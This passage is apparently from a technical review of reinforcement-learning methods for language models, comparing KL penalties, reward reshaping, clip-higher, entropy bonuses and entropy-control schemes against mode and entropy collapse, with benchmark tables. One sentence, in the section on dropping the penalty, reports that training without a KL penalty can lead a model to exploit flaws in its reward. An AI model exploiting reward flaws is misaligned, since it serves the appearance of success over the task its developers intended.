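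Limited flexibility can't fully explain the collapse. Dymetman also tested a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly, and it still collapsed at small β when training started from the base model. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the path that training takes also matters. The experiment with 1 and 2 is consistent with this, since a model with 3 billion parameters can surely represent a 9-to-1 choice between two tokens. Plain policy gradient causes drift between equally good answers, and a weak penalty does little to reverse it.

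Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same feedback at the level of final outcomes and say it makes collapse inevitable with or without a KL penalty. However, their theorem covers only expected reward without a penalty. With the penalty, the optimum keeps the odds between equally good outcomes the same as in the original model, so the penalty should pull the odds back if they drift, with a strength that depends on β.

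### Rewarding the rarer answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards so that all good responses have equal probability in the target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes the good response that the reference model finds likeliest as an anchor. Every other good response y then receives

R(anchor) + β ln( p₀(anchor) / p₀(y) )

In the example with two methods, at β = 0.1, the diagram solution gets an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22. This exactly cancels the 9-to-1 odds, so the target splits evenly between the two methods.

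With MARA, many runs of the experiment with 1 and 2 learned to give both numbers about equally often and still got the format right. The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on users' requests to chatbots, using a reward model to score its answers, and tested it on creative prompts. Two versions of MARA averaged 4.14 and 4.62 distinct answers per prompt, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 before training, with standard errors of about 0.25. Scores from a second reward model, not used in training, were also higher, at 1.45 and 1.60 compared with 1.32 for GRPO. The answers were no more varied in meaning than GRPO's, and less varied than the starting model's. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than a standard algorithm, though results varied a lot between runs.

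Giving every good response equal probability is a sensible target when there are two good responses, but it would be a strange one for long mathematical solutions. A checker that tests only the final answer accepts an enormous number of rambling or barely coherent texts, and a uniform target would give them nearly all the probability. In practice the policy would sample few of them, so MARA might still help, but GX-Chen and colleagues did not test it on such tasks.

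Sinha and colleagues use inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the share of responses in the group with the same outcome. If six of eight correct responses use algebra and two use a diagram, the rewards become 1.33 and 4. GRPO's advantages, which would otherwise all be zero, become −0.58 for algebra and +1.73 for the diagram. Training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward.

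One study tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, and measured the share of those answers that appeared in the trained model's samples. Every method compared used a KL penalty.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
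| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains, averaged over five runs, are far larger than MARA's. They also show that GRPO with a KL penalty can miss most valid answers.

The drug-design results are harder to trust. On a task called ALL-AMIDE, scaling found 1,478 high-scoring molecules and the standard algorithm found one. GX-Chen and colleagues ran the same standard algorithm on a task of that name, with the same score threshold, and found 5,433. The first 100 took only about 1,400 evaluations, well within the 5,000 that Sinha and colleagues allowed. They must have set up their baseline differently, and the comparison probably overstates the gain from scaling.

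Inverse probability scaling requires software that can tell when two responses reach the same outcome. This is easy when the outcome is a graph or a molecule. A typical maths problem has only one correct final answer, so a developer would have to group responses by solution method instead. Even where the scaling worked, Sinha and colleagues found that the policy still used only a few of the possible routes to each outcome.

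### Measuring distance the other way round

The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the policy's own responses, so responses the policy has stopped giving barely affect it. Forward KL averages over the original model's responses instead. In the earlier example, cutting diagrams from 10% of answers to 0.01% gives a penalty of 0.10 nats under reverse KL and 0.60 under forward KL. Forward KL grows without limit as the probability of a diagram approaches zero.

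Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, train directly towards the filtered model with a family of divergences set by a parameter α, which behave like forward KL when α is near 0 and like reverse KL when it is near 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step, and sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 unseen problems.

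GRPO without a penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model solved more problems when each was given 16 attempts. On one problem examined closely, GRPO wrote the same proof 16 times. With α at 0.25, the model solved more problems in 256 attempts than any other model tested, including the starting model, and was still considerably more reliable on a single attempt than before training. With α at 0.999, it behaved much like GRPO. GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) kept roughly the starting model's coverage, with only three problems becoming unsolvable, but it improved reliability on fewer problems than GRPO without the penalty. This result is the clearest evidence that the ordinary KL penalty can prevent collapse, though it comes from one model and one task.

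Li, Zhou and colleagues (*The Choice of Divergence*, 2025) use forward KL only on problems that the starting model already solves in most of eight attempts. On these problems, the model is trained on its original correct answers and gets no reward. On the rest, it is trained for reward with no KL penalty. A variant replaces forward KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries and also tested it on six mathematics benchmarks, although the training included no mathematics.

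| Llama-3.1-8B | Queries, one attempt | Queries, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.01 | 60.0% | 71.8% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL on mastered problems | 60.4% | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon on mastered problems | 62.8% | 72.4% | 60.2% |

The reverse KL penalty recovered over half of the lost pass@16 on queries but worsened the loss in mathematics. Forward KL did about as well on queries and preserved mathematical ability. The forward KL method also treats mastered problems separately, so rehearsing old answers may matter as much as the choice of divergence.

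Adding forward KL to the reward as an ordinary penalty is a different procedure. GX-Chen and colleagues show that following its gradient doesn't minimize the forward KL to any fixed target distribution, and in the experiment with 1 and 2, the policy trained this way also tended to collapse. This doesn't contradict the results of Li, Zhou and colleagues, because they applied forward KL to problems where no reward competed with it.

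### Why many reasoning recipes have no penalty

Dymetman reports that the DAPO team, among others, dropped the penalty because they considered it needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. The arithmetic partly supports this view. A one-point gain in reward can offset at most 1/β nats of divergence, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 1,000 at β = 0.001. A policy that diverges from the reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token accumulates 50 nats over 5,000 tokens. At β = 0.1 the penalty is then five points, more than any correct answer can earn.

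In principle, a model can become more accurate without moving so far from the reference model. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, keeping only its correct answers gives a model that solves it every time, at a divergence of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Training evidently doesn't find this solution, since strong penalties reduce accuracy in experiments. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that with β above 0.02, the reverse KL penalty did no better than DAPO.

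Many developers now use no penalty. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage has none, and Kruszewski and colleagues set β to zero by default, following earlier work, including Mistral's. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR, reports that weakening or removing the penalty can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable, lowers pass@1 or leads the model to exploit flaws in the reward. In the experiments on Lean proofs and database queries, pass@k was instead higher with the penalty.

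Researchers who keep the penalty usually set its coefficient, β, between 0.001 and 0.1. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains image models rather than language models, uses 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them, partly to prevent mode collapse.

The same β can also have different effects in different software. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers estimate the divergence from samples because they can't compute it over all possible responses. The correct gradient has two parts. One changes the estimated penalty on the sampled responses, and the other makes responses with a high penalty less likely. GRPO's usual implementation includes only the first, so it doesn't optimise the objective that yields the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this implementation may be closer to forward KL.

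Shah and colleagues compared four ways of adding the penalty when training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. Only one, which subtracts the simplest estimate of the penalty from the reward, gives the correct gradient on fresh samples. It trained stably and produced better models, both on mathematics and on college science questions. GRPO's version was also stable, but the other two caused instability or collapse. Shah and colleagues also found that a penalty can stabilize training when the responses come from an older copy of the policy. This is a reason to keep a penalty even if it does little to keep responses varied.

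## What does clip-higher do?

Clip-higher raises the limit on how far one batch of data can push up a token's probability. In training runs that make several updates per batch, it usually keeps policy entropy much higher, and it can push entropy well above its starting level. Its effect on accuracy is smaller and varies between experiments. It does nothing in runs that make only one update per batch.

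### The clipped objective

The probability ratio r is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data. It equals 1 when a new batch arrives and drifts as updates change the model. For each sampled token with advantage A, PPO and GRPO maximise

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces r with the nearest limit when r leaves the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The usual value of ε is 0.2, so the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Because the objective takes the smaller of the two products, each limit works in one direction only:

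| Advantage | Objective | Gradient stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | A × the smaller of r and 1.2 | r rises above 1.2 |
| Negative | A × the larger of r and 0.8 | r falls below 0.8 |

With an advantage of 1, the objective grows from 1 to 1.2 as the ratio rises from 1 to 1.2, and then stays there. A flat objective has zero gradient, so the token no longer contributes to the update. Its probability can still change, because updates for other tokens alter the same weights.

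Training software usually splits a batch into mini-batches and makes one update on each, so a response in the fourth mini-batch is used only after three updates on other responses. If those updates have already moved the probability of one of its tokens past the clipping limit in the direction of the token's advantage, that token contributes nothing to the fourth update.

Clipping does not limit the push on a token whose probability has moved the wrong way. If a token in a failed response has become 50% more likely, the objective still pushes it down, and the push grows with the token's ratio. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) describes a variant that also limits the push in this case. When Qwen3-4B was trained with the variant, entropy settled at about 0.39 nats, compared with 0.036 with GRPO. This fits the earlier analysis, in which pushing down unlikely tokens lowers entropy.

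### The DAPO recipe

*DAPO* reports that the upper limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. The limit therefore never stops tokens that start above 0.83. In the paper's runs, the tokens stopped by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

To counter entropy collapse, clip-higher raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The lower limit was not loosened because that was expected to drive the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

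The token at 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. This small difference compounds because the limit applies again in each batch. A token that hit the limit every time would climb from 0.01 to 0.1 in 13 batches under the old limit and 10 under the new one. In practice, tokens at 0.01 rarely appear often enough to climb this steadily.

Clip-higher was one of several changes that the developers added to GRPO one after another. They trained Qwen2.5-32B and scored each version on the 2024 AIME, averaging 32 attempts per problem:

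| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + clip-higher | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41% |
| + weighting all tokens equally, not all responses | 42% |
| + dropping problems with all or no responses correct | 50% |

Clip-higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points, and the last change for 8. Each row includes all the changes above it, so a different order could have given different increments. The table doesn't include the variation between runs, and two points on a 30-problem test is little evidence of a gain. The evidence that clip-higher affected entropy is stronger, since the entropy curve stayed clearly higher during training with it.

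### Why the two limits have opposite effects

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how each limit changes entropy. They split the entropy change at one position into a part due to the reward and a part due to each limit. For natural policy gradient, and leaving out a factor for how often training visits the position, their result is

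ΔH ≈ step size × ( E[A s] + E[|A| s; clipped low] − E[A s; clipped high] )

Here s = −ln p − H, which is positive when a token's probability p is below e^(−H), the threshold between likely and unlikely tokens in the earlier analysis. The first term is the covariance effect described above. The other two include only tokens that have passed the lower or upper limit.

Raising the probability of an unlikely token increases entropy, and lowering it reduces entropy. If the tokens affected by clipping are mostly unlikely ones, the upper limit therefore reduces entropy by blocking increases in their probability, while the lower limit protects entropy by blocking decreases.

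Park and colleagues argue that this holds because a pretrained model usually gives one token nearly all the probability. A token with probability 0.99 can't rise by 20%, and to fall by 20% it needs a logit change about 14 times as large as a token with probability 0.01 does. Clipping therefore acts almost entirely on unlikely tokens.

Their proof applies only to very concentrated distributions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the top token must have a probability of at least 98.6%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training on GSM8K and at 86% of positions after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions, but most of the entropy is at the others.

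Park and colleagues ran an experiment that directly addresses much of this gap. They gave Qwen2.5-3B one ordinary update, made four identical copies, and gave each copy a second update with no limits, each limit alone, or both. They then measured the entropy of all four on the same text, and repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and data.

| Limit switched on | Entropy change, other limit off | Entropy change, other limit on |
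|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.0005 nats | +0.0006 nats |
| Upper | −0.0016 nats | −0.0015 nats |

The directions of the effects match the theory under AdamW, the optimiser that developers use, and with weights shared across all positions. The upper limit had more than twice the effect of the lower limit, so standard clipping reduced entropy overall, by about 0.0009 nats in this one update. If the effect stayed constant, a hundred such updates would remove about 0.09 nats, a substantial part of the 0.25 to 0.37 nats that these models often start with.

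Xu and colleagues reached the same conclusion by estimating how each clipped token in a clip-higher run would have affected entropy. Most tokens clipped at the upper limit would have raised entropy, and most clipped at the lower limit would have lowered it.

### Random rewards

Training on random rewards, such as coin flips, isolates the effect of clipping. The covariance term then averages to zero, so any steady change in entropy must have another cause.

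Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way. With both clipping limits at the standard setting, entropy fell. Tightening the lower limit or loosening the upper one raised entropy, and the opposite changes lowered it. Entropy also fell with standard clipping in small Llama and OLMo models, although the OLMo run used a narrower clipping range. It fell whether the random rewards came from biased coins or a normal distribution.

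They also ran the test on a model with random weights, whose predictions were close to uniform. Its entropy barely changed under any setting, and they take this as evidence that the effect depends on the concentrated distributions of pretrained models. This evidence is weak, because a uniform distribution has the maximum entropy, and small updates near a maximum leave entropy almost unchanged.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With random rewards, entropy fell steadily when they used clipping and rose when they removed it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of the tokens in their runs on this model.

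Their analysis also explains why entropy can rise without clipping. On average, random updates have no first-order effect on entropy, but they have a second-order effect that depends on the shape of the distribution. With two tokens, entropy falls on average if the likelier token has a probability below about 0.82 and rises if the probability is higher. In a pretrained model, the most likely token's probability is above 0.82 at most positions.

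These results partly explain why models sharpen under random rewards, a question left open earlier, but they do not show that sharpening makes a model better. Park and colleagues suggest that falling entropy drives the benchmark gains some researchers have seen with random rewards. That is hard to reconcile with the runs by Chen, Li and colleagues, in which accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping, while entropy rose, and sometimes declined with clipping.

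Chen, Li and colleagues argue that the benefit depends on how often the model is already right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on harder problems from past AIME contests and saw no meaningful improvement after 20 epochs, while two stronger models improved in the early epochs on the same problems. Concentrating probability helps if the model already favours correct answers, but otherwise it can entrench mistakes.

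### Comparing clipping settings with real rewards

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five clipping settings and four updates per batch. Entropy before training was 0.37 nats. The accuracy columns show averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Allowed ratio | Final entropy, nats | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1.20 (standard) | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.80 to 1.28 (clip-higher) | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
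| 0.72 to 1.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 0.88 to 1.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No limits | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Every change moved entropy in the direction Park and colleagues' theory predicts. Clip-higher left far more entropy than removing both limits did, which suggests that the lower limit is essential to its success. With no limits, training can push the probabilities of unlikely tokens in failed responses towards zero. Clip-higher keeps the lower limit, which protects against this, and weakens the upper limit, which works against that protection.

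The extra entropy brought little benefit. Clip-higher raised pass@64 in mathematics by 2.5 points but lowered average accuracy by 1 point. On LiveCodeBench, the coding benchmark, its average accuracy was 5.9%, compared with 12.4% for standard GRPO.

Park and colleagues tried a stronger version that removes the upper limit and keeps the lower one at 0.8. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting. Average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between runs, while average accuracy stayed at about 38%. Removing the lower limit instead reduced pass@32 to 50.2%. In a separate sweep of 15 settings on a smaller model, higher entropy was associated with higher pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

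Cui and colleagues, who proposed the law linking entropy and accuracy, compared clip-higher with GRPO. Their results appear in *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the open-source training library verl. Clip-higher raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 38.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 47.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. These averages differ slightly from the plain means of the seven benchmark scores, which give gains of 0.8 and 1.3 points.

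The average for the 32-billion model hides large differences:

| Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO | Clip-higher |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.8% | 35.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.2% | 22.3% |
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 77.2% |
| Minerva | 45.5% | 43.0% |

Scores on the other three benchmarks fell by about a point or less, so the whole gain came from two 30-problem contests. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 2024 AIME score fell from 21.2% to 18.1%.

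Two other groups found larger gains. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with eight updates per batch, clip-higher raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 45.5% to 49.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 44.8% to 49.1% for Qwen3-4B. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@32 fell by two points on the 2024 AIME and by nearly one point on the 2025 contest. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varied the upper limit in DAPO runs on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 32.3% at 1.20, 40.6% at 1.26 and, judging by the relative differences the paper reports, about 39.7% at the standard 1.28.

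Clip-higher improved single-attempt accuracy in some experiments and, in others, the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct. Part of the disagreement may come from how the groups sampled their test answers. Xu and colleagues used top-p 0.7, which hides much of the variety that clip-higher preserves.

### One update per batch

With a single update per batch, every ratio is exactly 1 when the optimiser computes the gradient. No token has passed a limit, so changing the limits has no effect.

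Entropy falls even without clipping, as the single-update runs described earlier showed. It collapsed as quickly with one update as with eight in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but fell less far with one update in Jin and colleagues'. Clipping can therefore speed up a collapse but is not needed to cause one.

Park and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. When they removed the upper limit and kept the lower one, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under real ones. They attribute the difference to real rewards suppressing incorrect reasoning.

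Single-update training also makes clip-higher look less necessary for accuracy. Xu and colleagues' single-update GRPO averaged 50.1% on both models, while clip-higher averaged 49.8% and 49.1%. Single-update GRPO did this even though its entropy collapsed, but it used a higher learning rate.

Removing the clipping limits is riskier when a run makes several updates per batch. Jin and colleagues saw no instability with four updates per batch. But when Chen, Li and colleagues turned off clipping while training a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150, when the gradients exploded. That run used random rewards, so it only suggests what could happen with real ones.

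### When entropy rises too far

Clip-higher weakens one of the forces that lower entropy but doesn't steer entropy toward a target, so how entropy changes depends on the balance of the other forces. After several entropy experiments with a search agent, Verma concluded that clip-higher alone was not enough. In Jin and colleagues' run, entropy ended almost 50% above its starting value, while Xu and colleagues saw it oscillate.

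Wu and colleagues examined an overshoot in Qwen3-8B, where entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80, then stayed high and unstable after step 100, while accuracy stopped improving. Early on, the most common high-entropy tokens included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often open a new line of reasoning. By step 80, formulaic words such as "so" and "let" dominated. High entropy therefore did not mean that the model was still trying different approaches. But accuracy also levelled off in their run without clip-higher, so the spike can't be the only cause of the plateau.

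Most of the entropy growth in that run came from responses with negative advantages. *POPE* (2026), a paper on training with hard problems, suggests how the higher limit adds to this. On a hard problem, the few successful responses contain unlikely tokens, and a higher limit allows larger updates towards them. One or a few updates don't move most of the probability onto those tokens, but they do lower the probability of the tokens that were previously most likely. This flattens the distribution, and repeating it over many steps makes entropy explode.

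Raising the lower limit can also make entropy explode. In Park and colleagues' sweep, this happened at 0.9 with all three upper limits they tried, but not at 0.85. Entropy still collapsed in Jin and colleagues' run with a lower limit of 0.88, so no single pair of limits is safe for every model and training setup.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) points out that a uniformly higher limit also gives likely tokens more room to grow. For instance, a token with probability 0.5 can reach 0.64 instead of 0.60. The paper's method gives each token its own limits, with a higher upper limit for unlikely tokens and a lower one for likely tokens. Entropy rose steadily with this method.

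Petrenko and colleagues instead adjust one shared limit during training. Their method, ADAPO, starts with DAPO's upper ε of 0.28 and compares the current entropy with its value before training. It raises the upper ε by 5% if entropy is lower and reduces it by 5% if entropy is higher. The upper ε stays between 0.2, the standard setting, at which entropy usually falls, and 0.32. ADAPO still relies on clipping, so it too has no effect when training makes only one update per batch.

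## Which other methods keep entropy up, and what do they gain?

Clip-higher weakens only one cause of entropy loss, and it has no effect when training makes a single update per batch. Researchers have therefore tried adding entropy to the training objective, limiting updates on selected tokens, changing the balance between updates that raise entropy and those that lower it, and moving entropy towards a chosen value. In the developers' tests, the best versions raise average accuracy on mathematics by about 2 to 7 points over GRPO and 2 to 6 points over clip-higher. Other groups that tested some of these methods often found smaller gains.

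### Entropy bonuses

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs commonly add a bonus to the objective:

J = expected reward + λ × policy entropy

The coefficient λ sets how much reward one nat of entropy is worth. In language models, the plain entropy bonus has given weak and erratic results. Xu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points over GRPO. But entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps, responses became much longer, and pass@32 on the 2024 AIME fell from 59.8% to 50.1%. In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried three coefficients on the same model. Accuracy barely changed at 0.01 and 0.03 and fell by more than 4 points at 0.05.

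Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, attributes the problem with the entropy bonus to the size of the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, so the bonus pushes the policy to spread probability over every token, including the tens of thousands that make no sense at a given point. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 99%. If the other 1% goes to a single sensible alternative, the entropy is 0.056 nats. If it is split equally among 100,000 senseless tokens, the entropy is 0.171 nats, so the bonus is about three times as large.

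Shen also proves a limit on how much reward a policy trained with the bonus can lose. The limit includes the term

λ × (L ln V − ln N)

where L is the maximum response length, V is the vocabulary size and N is the number of optimal responses. With 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and λ = 0.002, the first part alone comes to about 23, whereas a pass-or-fail reward can never fall by more than 1. The whole term drops below 1 only if more than about one in 10²¹⁷ of all possible texts is optimal. Readable correct solutions are far rarer than that, so if only they count as optimal, the limit guarantees nothing. A worst-case limit doesn't show that the bonus must fail, but a simulation with 100,000 possible actions points the same way. The plain bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal and did not help when five or fewer were.

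Shen's remedy, AEnt, drops roughly the least likely third of the vocabulary at each position, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and uses the entropy of the result as the bonus. It also adjusts λ during training. In the main experiment, each step raised λ by 0.002 times the shortfall when this clamped entropy was below 0.15 nats, and lowered λ by 0.002 times the excess when it was above 0.24 nats. Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus, described earlier, follows the same principle with a single threshold.

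Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, AEnt beat GRPO by 1.8 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 2.8 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The plain entropy bonus beat GRPO by 0.3 and 0.9 points on the same models. Shen did not test clip-higher. Shen also used the test scores to choose each method's best checkpoint, which probably inflates all the figures a little.

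It isn't clear which part of AEnt produces the gain. The clamp drops a third of a 100,000-token vocabulary from the entropy calculation, which lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.5 to 11.1 nats, so Shen's formula predicts little benefit from it. A version with a constant λ scored about as well as the adaptive one, though its entropy rose sharply midway through training and its responses grew longer and more repetitive.

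### Restraining a few tokens

Cui and colleagues traced much of the collapse to a tiny fraction of tokens and proposed two methods that limit updates on those tokens. Both use the covariance score described earlier, which combines a token's log-probability with its advantage.

As described in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Clip-Cov randomly picks a fixed number of tokens whose scores fall in a chosen band and sets their gradients to zero. KL-Cov keeps the gradients but adds a penalty on the highest-scoring tokens when the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies this penalty to the top 0.02% of tokens, with a coefficient of 1. Unlike the KL penalty discussed earlier, this one doesn't keep the policy close to the reference model, so the policy can still drift a long way over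 many batches.

As the earlier analysis of extreme scores suggests, both methods probably work largely by protecting unlikely tokens that appeared in failed responses.

Cui and colleagues included both methods in the comparison on the verl documentation page described earlier, which used the DAPO problems for training. On Qwen2.5-32B, Clip-Cov averaged 50.3% and KL-Cov 52.2% over seven mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO averaged 45.8% and clip-higher 47.2%. On Qwen2.5-7B, Clip-Cov averaged 40.4% and KL-Cov 40.6%, while GRPO and clip-higher both averaged just under 39%. After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's stayed more than ten times as high. About two-thirds of KL-Cov's gain over GRPO on the larger model came from the two AIME contests, with about 15 points on each. It gained less than a point on MATH-500 and Minerva.

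Other groups have seen smaller gains, though on smaller models. Wang, Li and colleagues found that KL-Cov beat GRPO by 0.6 to 0.8 points on three Qwen models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues found that Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both beat clip-higher by about a point or less on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For Qwen3-4B, they report averages of 48.9% for Clip-Cov and 49.2% for KL-Cov, but the six scores listed for each method average about 50.3%. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, found Clip-Cov slightly worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B.

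Clip-Cov doesn't guarantee stable training either. In Yu and colleagues' run with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Responses ran up to the length limit, and the share with a properly boxed answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. With nearly every response wrong, the model had almost nothing to learn from, and Clip-Cov's mask rarely came into play. This was only one run, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

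Verma used Clip-Cov outside mathematics, on the search agent. Entropy had collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. With Clip-Cov, entropy still oscillated, but the oscillations shrank over time.

### Training only on uncertain tokens

The experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, which trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, is also a method for keeping entropy up. It computes each token's entropy under the current policy and sets the objective to zero for tokens outside the top 20% of the batch. Training on the top 20% kept overall entropy higher than training on the top 10%, the top 50% or all tokens.

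Their baseline was the full DAPO recipe, which already includes clip-higher, so the gains are in addition to any from clip-higher. After training on the DAPO problems, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 4.1 points for Qwen3-32B, 3.0 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model. They suggest that the smallest model lacks the capacity to benefit from more exploration.

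The trained models also wrote longer responses, by 24% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 61% for the 14-billion-parameter model, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. When Wang and colleagues continued training the largest model with a length limit of about 30,000 tokens instead of 20,000, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 63.5% to 68.1%.

Wang and colleagues prefer clip-higher to an entropy bonus because a bonus raises entropy everywhere, including at the many positions where only one token makes sense. Clip-higher affects tokens with high probability ratios. They found that these tokens tend to be at uncertain positions, where randomness does little harm.

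### Balancing the updates

Xu and colleagues' method, On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), works with a single update per batch, where clip-higher can't. It first estimates how each sampled token's update would change entropy, using a simplified version of the formula by Hao and colleagues:

ΔH ≈ −step size × A × (1 − p)² × (ln p + H)

Here A is the token's advantage, p is its probability and H is the entropy at its position. Let U be the total of all the estimated increases in a batch and D the total size of all the decreases. OPEFO computes

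w = (D − U) / (D + U)

and multiplies entropy-raising updates by 1 + w and entropy-lowering ones by 1 − w. If the decreases total 3 and the increases 1, then w is 0.5. The increases grow to 1.5, the decreases shrink to 1.5, and the estimated net change is zero.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B were trained on the DAPO problems and scored by their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. OPEFO beat GRPO by about 7 points on both models and clip-higher by 2.6 and 2.8 points. Most of the gain over GRPO came from switching to a single update per batch, which raised accuracy even though entropy still collapsed. Balancing the updates added only 2.3 and 1.8 points. OPEFO also had the highest pass@32 on the 2024 AIME, at 62.4%, compared with 61.3% for single-update GRPO and 57.7% for clip-higher.

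The average value of w during training was about 0.001, so OPEFO typically changed the weights by only about a tenth of a percent. This could be enough in principle, because the net fall in entropy is a small difference between large opposing effects, but a 2-point gain in accuracy from so small a change is still surprising. With w held at 0.001, accuracy was 49.8%. Xu and colleagues count this as an improvement on single-update GRPO, but they compare it with 45.5%, which is the score of ordinary GRPO in their main results. Single-update GRPO scored 50.1% there, so the constant w did not help. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the runs that adjusted w from batch to batch, which seem to be single runs.

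### Steering entropy to a value or along a curve

SCOPE-RL holds entropy near a target by adding a few correct responses sampled at a different temperature. Before each update it computes

T = 1 + target entropy − current entropy

and keeps T between 0.8 and 1.2. With a target of 0.5 nats and a current entropy of 0.4, T is 1.1. The policy then writes 64 extra responses at that temperature, alongside the usual 4,096, and training reinforces the correct ones. At a higher temperature, correct responses contain more unlikely tokens, and reinforcing unlikely tokens raises entropy. When entropy is above the target, T falls below 1 and the effect reverses.

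Wang, Li and colleagues tested each part of the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy collapsed to 0.018 nats by step 350 when they added extra correct responses generated at the ordinary temperature. It also collapsed when they kept the extra wrong responses alongside the correct ones. The method deliberately treats the extra responses as if the policy had generated them at temperature 1, and it no longer controlled entropy when this mismatch was corrected.

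They also used the method to ask how much entropy is best:

| Target entropy, nats | Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no target | 51.6% |
| 0.25 | 53.0% |
| 0.50 | 54.8% |
| 0.75 | 53.5% |
| 1.00 | 53.1% |

Every target beat GRPO, but accuracy did not keep rising with entropy. Accuracy differed by less than 2 points between targets, so the best target is uncertain. On Qwen2.5-7B, SCOPE-RL also avoided the loss of coverage that GRPO caused. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 80.0% of the 2024 AIME, the GRPO model 73.3% and the SCOPE-RL model 86.7%, which is two problems more than the base model.

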